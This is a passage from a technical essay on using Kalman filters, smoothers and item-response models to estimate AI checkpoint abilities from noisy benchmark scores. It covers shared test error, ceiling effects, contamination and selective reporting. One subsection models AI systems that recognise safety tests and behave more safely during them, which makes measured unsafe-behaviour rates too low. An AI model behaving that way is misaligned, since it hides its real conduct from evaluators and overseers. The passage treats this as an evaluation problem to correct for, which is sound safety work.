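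The capability measures show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll describes METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that this ability can improve without much change in the loss. Large gains can also fail to show up in the loss. Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. So a sudden fall in loss is a reason to raise $Q$ for that step, but a steady loss is not enough reason to keep $Q$ small.

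### Transition models that allow for breaks

The simplest remedy is to give each step its own $Q$, based on what the developer did. The evaluator could start with a variance proportional to the amount of training between checkpoints, or to the change in the weights, and apply a multiplier when the data mix, learning rate or training stage changes. They should set these multipliers before seeing the later scores. Otherwise, they could choose a large multiplier wherever they wanted to avoid revising an earlier estimate.

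For steady improvement, the evaluator can add a drift term:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + d + q_k$$

If $d$ is 4 points per checkpoint, the third score in the example is 6 points above its prediction instead of 12. Smoothing then raises the second checkpoint's estimate from 63 to 64.5 and lowers the first's from 62 to 61.25. Including $d$ prevents ordinary progress from raising old estimates, but a constant $d$ fails to do so when progress speeds up.

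If the evaluator does not know whether a break occurred, they can use a switching model, which calculates the estimate both ways and weights the answers by their probabilities. Suppose that before the third score they give a 10 percent probability to a break with a $Q$ of 392, and a 90 percent probability to the usual $Q$ of 8. The table gives the smoothed estimate for the second checkpoint, which was 61 before the third test:

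| Third score | Probability of a break | Estimate with $Q$ fixed at 8 | Estimate from the switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 4% | 62 | 62.0 |
| 73 | 20% | 64 | 63.5 |
| 81 | 91% | 66 | 61.8 |
| 93 | over 99% | 69 | 61.6 |

With a fixed $Q$, the revision keeps growing with the third score. With the switching model, the revision is largest after a moderate surprise and very small after an enormous one, which is better explained by a change in the AI model. A third score of 73 leaves real doubt about whether it was lucky, and a fourth score could settle this only if it was fairly precise.

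If a break can occur at any step, each step doubles the number of possible histories. Thirty checkpoints have about 540 million, so software has to discard or merge the less likely ones. Another option is a heavy-tailed distribution for the steps, such as Student's t, under which most changes are small but huge ones are much more common than under a Gaussian. Extreme later scores then also have almost no effect on the earlier estimate, and no list of possible breaks is needed. In both cases the beliefs are no longer Gaussian, and approximate filters and smoothers may violate the coherence condition slightly.

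#### Detecting a change

Change-point detection looks for the time at which a series began to behave differently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, applies it to deployed models by computing a score $Z_t$ for each interaction, such as whether the model refused a request. The monitor raises an alarm at the first time $\tau$ when a statistic $W_t$ exceeds a limit $b$:

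$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. One common statistic adds up standardised innovations after subtracting an allowance of 0.5 from each, and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. In the checkpoint example it reaches only 1.6 after the third score, well below a typical limit of 4. A deployed model that answers thousands of requests a day provides a monitor with far more data than three checkpoints do. Xie adds that after a break, developers may need to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. An evaluator would likewise have to re-estimate $Q$ and $R$ for the new period.

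Evaluators can interpret a drift alarm only if they know how much an unchanged model's results vary. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected changes of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven clearly did, so averaging can hide the drift a safety evaluator wants to find.

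Kaplan also fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One reasoning model's answers hardly changed until that share reached 90 percent. But its measured internal activity shifted steadily as the share grew, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched its reasoning off. These versions were trained separately and were not successive checkpoints, but they show that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. If successive checkpoints behaved this way, a bad result at the last one would be a good reason to doubt the earlier passes, and an evaluator who assumed the model had changed suddenly would wrongly leave the earlier estimates unchanged. Retesting the earlier checkpoints with reasoning switched off would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

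### A fresh test of old checkpoints

The decisive test of how much to revise earlier estimates is to give old checkpoints a new set of questions and see whether the filtered or the smoothed estimates predict the results better. Better transition models can't settle this if the only evidence for them is the record they were fitted to. Epoch AI's comparison of curves uses the same principle, but it tests predictions of new models' results.

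The evaluator first fixes both estimates for each checkpoint, using the same scores and parameters, so that they differ only in their use of later checkpoints. The new questions should cover the same class of tasks but come from outside the original test. If they repeated the old questions, smoothing could look better than it is, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to find the same questions easy. With $f_k$ as the fresh score, the evaluator then fits

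$$f_k - m_{k|k} = a + b\,(m_{k|T} - m_{k|k}) + \varepsilon_k.$$

The constant $a$ absorbs any general difference in difficulty between the tests. The coefficient $b$ is 1 if the smoother's revisions are right on average, and 0 if later checkpoints reveal nothing about earlier ones. A value of 0.4 would mean that evaluators should make only 40 percent of each revision, and a negative value would mean that the revisions go in the wrong direction.

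This regression needs fewer checkpoints than a comparison of average errors. In a long run with the example's variances and 1,500 fresh questions per checkpoint, the standard error of $b$ would be about 0.5 with ten checkpoints and 0.3 with thirty. If the smoother is right, the evaluator would need about 50 checkpoints for the smoother's advantage in mean squared error to reach two standard errors. The evaluator should choose checkpoints at least four apart, because revisions at neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

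Training runs and releases need separate tests, because a good result from closely spaced pretraining checkpoints would not justify using o3's results to revise GPT-4o's estimate. Among releases, the evaluator should separate pairs that share a base model from pairs that do not, and report abilities separately from rates of unsafe behaviour. Any one company may have too few releases for this test. With eight releases and a $Q$ of 40, the standard error of $b$ would be about 0.8, too large to distinguish 0 from 1, so several companies would have to pool their results.

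An evaluator who has given a checkpoint 1,500 fresh questions no longer needs smoothing to estimate that checkpoint's ability. Comparing the smoothed estimate with the new results is useful for judging smoothed estimates of checkpoints that nobody can test again, but only if those checkpoints changed in much the same way as the ones that survive.

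## Where the linear-Gaussian assumptions fail for benchmark scores

The observation model is another source of disagreement about revising old estimates. The worked example treats each score as the checkpoint's ability plus an independent Gaussian error with a fixed variance of 16. Real benchmark scores are percentages of correct answers, so they must fall between 0 and 100, and their error variance depends on ability. Evaluators also tend to give every checkpoint the same questions, which makes the errors dependent.

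The Kalman filter does not need Gaussian errors. Uhlmann and Julier (2022) explain this in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, where they collect a dozen passages from the literature that imply otherwise. Kalman's least-squares derivation uses only the means, variances and correlations of the errors. If those are right, no other weighted average of the scores has a smaller mean squared error than the filter's estimate, and the same is true of the smoother. An estimator that is not a weighted average can still do better, as the switching model does when a break may have occurred.

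The guarantee also doesn't cover probabilities. In the release example, the estimate of 62 with a variance of 8 gave a 14.4 percent chance that the checkpoint's ability exceeded 65, but that figure relied on the bell curve. For a distribution with the same mean and variance but a different shape, the chance that the ability is 3 or more points above the estimate could be as high as 47 percent.

Uhlmann and Julier add that nobody knows error variances exactly, and that the least-squares approach allows for cautious overestimates. An evaluator who sets $Q$ and $R$ somewhat too high gets error bars that are too wide, which is usually safer than error bars that are too narrow. This protection disappears if the errors are correlated but the evaluator treats them as independent.

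### Scores near 0 and 100 percent

If a model has probability $p$ of answering each of $N$ independently drawn questions correctly, its score has a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. On the log-odds scale, where the property can take any value, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N\,p(1-p)}.$$

The two scales give opposite impressions of how precise a high score is. These are the figures for a test of 200 questions:

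| True success rate | Standard error of the score | Variance on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.020 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 0.031 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 0.105 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 0.505 |

A score near 95 percent measures the success rate precisely but ability imprecisely, because large differences in ability produce small differences in the score. A smoother that uses one value of $R$ for the whole record will therefore weight some scores wrongly, whether it works on the success-rate scale or the ability scale. A random walk in percentage points can also predict impossible values. If the estimate for one checkpoint is 97 with a variance of 8, the model predicts a 23 percent chance that the next checkpoint's ability is above 100 percent.

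Many evaluators calculate a standard error from the observed score, which fails at scores of 0 and 100 percent because the estimated standard error is zero. If the evaluator uses zero as $R$, the filter's gain is 1 and the variance of its estimate is 0. The factor $G_k$ in the backward pass is then also 0, so later results can't change the estimate. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, since neither score has finite log-odds.

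Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true success rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which remains sensible at the extremes, or a Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior on the success rate. After $S$ correct answers out of $N$, the posterior is

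$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+N-S).$$

For 200 correct answers out of 200, this gives a 95 percent interval from 98.2 to 99.99 percent. The interval is narrow in percentage points but runs from 4 to 9 in log-odds. The same formula applies to rare failures. Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent had no critical failures in 35 recordings. Under a uniform prior, that result would leave a 5 percent chance that the true failure rate was above 8 percent.

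Ceilings can hide differences between models. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) report in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* that a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model scored 91.3 and 90.4 percent on GPQA but differed by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA. SuperGPQA has different questions, so the gap may partly reflect differences in knowledge.

Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero. With four options, a model that guesses scores 25 percent on average, and on 200 questions its score has a standard error of 3.1 points. A score of 27 percent therefore does little to distinguish a model that guesses on every question from one that can answer a few. About half of models that only guess will score below 25 percent, and if the observation model includes the guessing floor, no level of ability gives an expected score that low.

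#### All-or-nothing tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an extreme example of both limits. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, is a simulated company network that a model must break into without help. With cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

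These results show a large change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but they do not determine its size. With a uniform prior, 11 successes out of 11 leave a 5 percent chance that the true success rate is below 78 percent, and they set no upper limit on ability. Success rates on the range also do not distinguish the two Astra models, but the median successful run cost about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

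Tests with several difficulty levels give more information about the size of the jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, success rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. In log-odds, the three increases are about 2.3, 0.9 and 1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol also did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, which is odd if those levels reflect difficulty for AI models. A single ability on a single scale may not describe these results well.

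Partial credit also provides information, because counting completed steps distinguishes a model that almost succeeded from one that failed immediately. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. But the steps are not 32 independent questions, because a model that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones.

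*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. This doubling is not clear evidence of progress. If the two checkpoints were equally able, nine successes in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly 37 percent of the time.

#### The shape of the curve

Near the top of a test's range, estimates also depend on the choice of curve relating ability to success. In March 2026, METR compared several reasonable curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then close to the limit of METR's task suite. The estimated 50 percent time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' estimates generally varied less.

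The standard logistic curve can lower a model's 50 percent horizon when the model performs better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fit. With few very long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50 percent horizon but almost doubled the 80 percent horizon, to just over 2 hours.

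If an evaluator smoothed such horizons across releases, this error could spread to the estimates for earlier models. As one remedy, METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, so that an occasional careless failure has less influence on the slope.

### Errors that every checkpoint shares

Shared test error is a more serious problem for smoothing than bounded scores. Suppose the questions happen to suit this model family, or the grader is slightly lenient. Every score then contains the same unknown error $b$:

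$$y_k = x_k + b + r_k, \qquad b \sim N(0, B)$$

Thesis9 reports that a configuration mistake in the Zero Energy test gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Further runs with the same mistake would not have averaged out its effect.

In the worked example, the first checkpoint's filtered estimate gives its score a weight of 1/2, so it takes on half of $b$. The smoothed estimate gives the three scores weights of 11/32, 6/32 and 4/32, so it takes on 21/32 of $b$. If the evaluator ignores the shared error, the true error variances are

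$$\text{filtered: } 8 + 0.25B, \qquad \text{smoothed: } 5.5 + 0.431B.$$

Smoothing therefore makes the estimate worse once $B$ exceeds about 13.8 (a shared error of about 3.7 points). With $B = 16$, the actual variance is 12 for the filter and 12.4 for the smoother, but the smoother's computed variance is still 5.5.

The evaluator can keep the Kalman filter and correct this by adding $b$ to the state as a component that never changes. With $B = 16$, the first checkpoint's variance is then 10.7 after its own score and 9.7 after all three. Smoothing helps again, but reduces the variance by only 1.0, compared with 2.5 when the test has no shared error. The scores also move the estimates less, to 61.3 for the filter and 61.8 for the smoother instead of 62 and 63.

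The benefit is small because a better first checkpoint and an easier test would raise all three scores equally. The scores suggest that $x_1 + b$ is about 3.6 points higher than expected. Since the evaluator was equally uncertain about $x_1$ and $b$, the calculation divides the 3.6 points equally between them. Even if later scores revealed $x_1 + b$ exactly, the variance of $x_1$ would still be 8. Testing the first checkpoint on a different set of questions, with its own independent errors of the same sizes, would reduce the variance from 10.7 to 8 immediately.

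#### How much of the sampling error is shared

In the worked example, $R = 16$ is the sampling variance of a 150-question test. Treating it as independent error assumes that each checkpoint answers 150 new questions. If all the checkpoints answer the same 150, some of this variance belongs in $B$.

Let $p_j$ be the probability that a checkpoint answers question $j$ correctly. The sampling variance then has two parts:

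$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{N} + \frac{E[p_j(1-p_j)]}{N}$$

Part of the error in a benchmark score comes from which questions the test happens to include, and checkpoints share this error to the extent that the same questions are hard for them. Another part comes from randomness in the answers and is independent from one run to the next. Evaluators can estimate this second part by asking each question repeatedly, as Wang and colleagues do with 40 trials per question.

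Suppose a fraction $s$ of the variance of 16 is shared. The filter's error variance for the first checkpoint remains 8, because it uses only one score. For a smoother that treats all the errors as independent, it is

$$5.5 + 4.19\,s,$$

so smoothing is worse than filtering once the shared fraction exceeds about 60 percent.

Real benchmarks may well exceed that. On the 1,172 questions in ARC Challenge's standard test set, a score near 40 percent has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. But *Signal and Noise* reports a range of scores over a run's last 30 checkpoints that implies a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. If this is typical, neighbouring checkpoints share more than nine tenths of the sampling variance, and averaging their scores cannot remove that shared part.

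A model's errors can also be correlated within one test. If 150 reading questions come from 30 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five questions about it wrong. A correlation of 0.25 between answers about the same passage would double the error variance from 16 to 32. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such groups still gives unreliable intervals on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group.

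METR accounts for related tasks by resampling whole task families when it calculates confidence intervals. It does this separately for each model, so the intervals don't show how much error two models share. An evaluator who used those intervals to set $R$ would treat the shared error as independent, and the smoother would appear to average out error that remains in its estimates.

The shared error may also vary between models. METR estimates that correcting for noise in human completion times would reduce Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 25 to 40 percent but would have little effect on models before Opus 4.5. It considers the size of the correction very uncertain. The effect differs because the tasks with the longest estimated lengths are more likely to be overestimated, and only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks. The error therefore affects the trend as well as the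 levels, so a single $b$ cannot represent it.

#### When the test itself is the target

The choice of questions counts as error when estimating what NIST calls generalized accuracy, but not when estimating benchmark accuracy. When a contract requires a model to pass a particular list of 150 checks, for example, only randomness in the model's answers counts as error. If the model always gives the same answers, its score has no error, and results from later checkpoints should not change it.

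Now suppose the target is generalized accuracy, the answers are still deterministic, and the error from question choice is the same for every checkpoint. The first score equals $x_1 + b$, and later scores add information only about how much ability has changed since then. With $B = 16$, the variance of $x_1$ is 8 after the first score and stays at 8 however many checkpoints follow. So on a fixed test with no random error, smoothing cannot improve the estimate for either target.

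Real checkpoints rarely share all of their error, because they answer somewhat different questions correctly. Smoothing removes only the errors that are new at each checkpoint, so evaluators can benefit more from it by giving successive checkpoints different questions from the same pool. This makes comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints noisier, because errors they would have shared no longer cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

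The same distinction applies to cyber ranges. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about performance on Zero Energy, but they are weaker evidence about well-defended networks in general because they are repeated trials of a single question.

### Later discoveries about what an old score measured

An evaluator sometimes learns later that a score depended on something besides ability. They then have to correct the observation model and rerun the filter before smoothing again, just as they have to rerun it after finding a grading bug.

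#### Contamination

Contamination means a model learned the test's questions or answers in training. It can also inflate the smoothed estimates of earlier models that weren't trained on the leaked questions. Suppose a private version of the test shows that leaked questions added 5 points to the third checkpoint's score of 73, and the first two checkpoints weren't trained on them. Correcting the score to 68 lowers the second checkpoint's smoothed estimate from 64 to 62.75 and the first's from 63 to 62.4.

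If the test is public, models' exposure to its questions may grow with each release, producing a steady rise in scores that looks like improving ability. An evaluator cannot separate the two using public scores alone and needs private questions. A gap between public and private results is still ambiguous. When METR excluded the public tasks in its suite, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent.

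Most of that drop came from a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks of the same type. METR therefore suspects the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

#### Selective reporting

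Suppose a developer tests every checkpoint once but publishes only scores that beat the filter's prediction. An evaluator who knows this rule doesn't need to adjust the published scores, because the decision to publish depends only on the score, which is already in the calculation. The missing scores are also informative, because each must have been at or below the prediction.

In the worked example, the predicted score for the second checkpoint is 62, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A score the developer withholds was probably below 62, by 4.5 points on average. The estimate for the second checkpoint should therefore fall to 59.7 and the estimate for the first to 60.9. A standard filter skips the missing score and leaves both at 62. If the developer later publishes the score, the evaluator can use it instead of this inference.

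Publishing the best of several runs biases the score upwards, as does taking the best of several settings. To correct for the selection among runs, the evaluator needs to know how many there were.

#### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, the test score underestimates how often it behaves unsafely in ordinary use. Let $a$ be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, $u_t$ its rate of unsafe behaviour in those scenarios, and $u_r$ its rate elsewhere. The test measures

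$$a\,u_t + (1-a)\,u_r.$$

Suppose $u_t$ is 2 percent and $u_r$ is 20 percent for two successive releases. The first recognises half of the scenarios as tests, so its measured rate is 11 percent. The second recognises 90 percent of them, so its measured rate is 3.8 percent. A smoother that used these figures as the rates in ordinary use would lower its estimate for the first release. If the evaluator then discovers how often the first release recognised the test, the estimate of that release's rate in ordinary use should rise from 11 to 20 percent.

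This correction becomes less reliable as recognition becomes more common. For the second release, the evaluator has to divide by $1 - a = 0.1$, which multiplies any sampling error by ten. With 500 scenarios, a standard error of 0.9 points becomes almost 9 points, even if $a$ and $u_t$ are known exactly, so more realistic tests would help more than a better smoother.

### Filters and smoothers for counts

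For bounded scores, an evaluator can replace the Gaussian observation model with a binomial one. If the property is ability in log-odds, the number of correct answers $s_k$ out of $N$ has the distribution

$$s_k \mid x_k \sim \text{Binomial}\big(N,\ \sigma(x_k)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that converts log-odds to probabilities. This gives each score the right precision and handles scores of 0 and 100 percent without special treatment. A perfect score makes low abilities implausible and leaves high ones open. But the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the evaluator needs another way to calculate it.

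#### The extended Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter replaces the S-curve with its tangent line at the predicted ability. It takes the predicted success rate $p = \sigma(m_{k|k-1})$, uses the curve's slope there as $H = p(1-p)$, and sets $R = p(1-p)/N$. The rest of the update is unchanged. Because $R$ depends on the predicted rate instead of the observed one, a perfect score no longer implies zero error.

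The straight line works well when the new score is close to its prediction, and badly near a ceiling. Suppose the evaluator predicts a success rate of 90 percent, or log-odds of 2.2 with a variance of 0.25, and the model then answers all 200 questions correctly:

| Method | Estimated log-odds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 3.11 | 0.21 |
| Exact calculation | 3.60 | 0.33 |

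The extended filter's estimate corresponds to a success rate of 95.7 percent, at which a perfect score would happen about once in 6,000 tests. The straight line reaches 100 percent at log-odds of 3.3, which keeps the estimate from going much higher. The backward pass would also make the revision to the previous checkpoint's estimate about a third too small. A few extra rounds of calculation, redrawing the line at each new estimate until the estimate settles, remove most of the error and give log-odds of 3.57, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

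TrueSkill uses another approximation, moment matching. After each result, it replaces the exact posterior with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. In the example, the mean would be 3.60 and the variance 0.33. This still discards the posterior's skew, and these small losses can accumulate over a long record.

#### Grids and particles

A grid avoids the Gaussian approximation by restricting ability to a fixed list of values. Duffield and colleagues use this method for sports ratings. The calculation can be checked by hand for the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones. Suppose the success rate there can be 20, 50 or 80 percent, with equal prior probabilities. Between the checkpoints, it moves to each neighbouring level with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same.

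The filter multiplies each level's prior probability by the probability of 3 successes in 10 attempts. For the backward step, the evaluator calculates how probable the newer checkpoint's 6 successes would be if the older checkpoint were at each level, allowing for a possible move between them. Multiplying the filtered probabilities by these numbers, and rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the smoothed probabilities:

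| Older checkpoint's success rate | Filtered probability | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 20% |
| 50% | 37% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The average success rate rises from 31 to 44 percent. The revision is large because ten attempts are weak evidence and the transition model makes a change of level unlikely. Someone who thought the newer checkpoint had received substantial extra training would allow for more change and revise less.

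A practical grid would have a few hundred levels. The computation grows with the square of that number, but it is still trivial for a single ability and a few dozen checkpoints. With several abilities, the number of combinations of levels soon becomes too large.

Particle methods instead represent the distribution by a large random sample of possible abilities. The filter moves each particle by a random step from the transition model, weights it by the probability of the observed score given that ability, and resamples to favor the more plausible particles. The smoother then works backwards, reweighting earlier particles by how likely they were to lead to the later ones. According to Duffield and colleagues, the method can represent the full distribution, but it introduces random simulation error. That error can be large after a very surprising score, because few particles will be close to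 an ability that would make the score likely.

All these methods correct the shape of the observation model. None of them detects a shared error that the evaluator has left out.

### Item-response models and adaptive tests

Item-response models apply the kind of curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out three common versions. The simplest uses only ability and difficulty, the second adds a slope for each question, called its discrimination, and the third adds a guessing floor. In the notation used here, the third version is

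$$P(\text{correct}) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(x_k - d_j)\big),$$

where $d_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, $a_j$ its discrimination and $c_j$ its floor.

A dynamic item-response model combines this with a transition model for $x_k$. Because the same $d_j$ appears in every checkpoint's results, the model can represent the error from question choice as shared, provided it treats the difficulties as uncertain. Without information from outside the series, such as other AI models' answers, it still cannot separate checkpoint ability from question difficulty, just as the evaluator could not separate $x_1$ from $b$ given only their sum.

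Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, point out that random-walk transitions make the prior variance keep growing in item response models, which social scientists use to track people's opinions. Estimates late in the record can therefore become too extreme, as with US Supreme Court justices near the end of their careers. In the worked example, the prior variance would grow from 16 at the first checkpoint to 248 at the thirtieth. Chen and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, which gives every date the same prior variance and makes abilities at nearby dates similar. Their method also allows more flexible response curves.

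They add that the random walk makes it hard to use future observations when estimating the present. That is true of a filter, but a smoother with the same random walk does use them. Their alternative would also need changes for AI models. It assumes that traits vary smoothly around a constant average, so it would tend to pull estimates for rapidly improving checkpoints towards that average and blur sudden breaks. Adding an upward trend would help with the first problem.

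#### Choosing questions for each checkpoint

An evaluator can also improve the measurements before any smoothing takes place. Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, introduced, chooses questions to suit each checkpoint. It first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the answers of 102 other language models. It then asks the new checkpoint one question at a time, updates its estimated ability, and picks the question with the most Fisher information at that ability:

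$$I_j = a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

This measures how much the answer should improve the estimate. It is highest for questions that discriminate well and that the checkpoint has an even chance of answering correctly. Weak checkpoints therefore get easier questions than strong ones.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six training runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, and six benchmarks. They measured how much scores jumped between consecutive checkpoints, relative to the overall improvement during the run. With 100 questions per benchmark, this figure was 19.8 for ordinary accuracy on random questions, 17.8 for item-response scoring of random questions and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. Most of the reduction therefore came from choosing better questions. Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, 0.01 per 100 compared with 0.75 for random selection.

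Fluid Benchmarking also delays ceiling effects. In the last 30 percent of one training run, accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while Fluid Benchmarking's ability estimates kept rising. The evaluator can also stop asking questions once the estimate is precise enough, which took about 20 questions early in one run and more than 80 midway. Stopping this way gives every checkpoint roughly the same error variance on the ability scale, as the simple Kalman filter assumes.

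Fluid Benchmarking reduces noise without using neighbouring checkpoints' scores, so unlike smoothing, it doesn't depend on a transition model. It also reduces how much smoothing can help. In a long run with $Q = 8$, smoothing reduces the variance from 8 to 5.3 if $R$ is 16, but only from 2.9 to 2.3 if better questions reduce $R$ to 4.

The method estimates question difficulty from older models' results. If none of those models solved some of the questions, it cannot rank those questions by difficulty, and its ability estimate for a new model strong enough to solve some of them will be imprecise. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates with newer models' results. Like any joint refit, those updates can change the ability estimates for earlier checkpoints.
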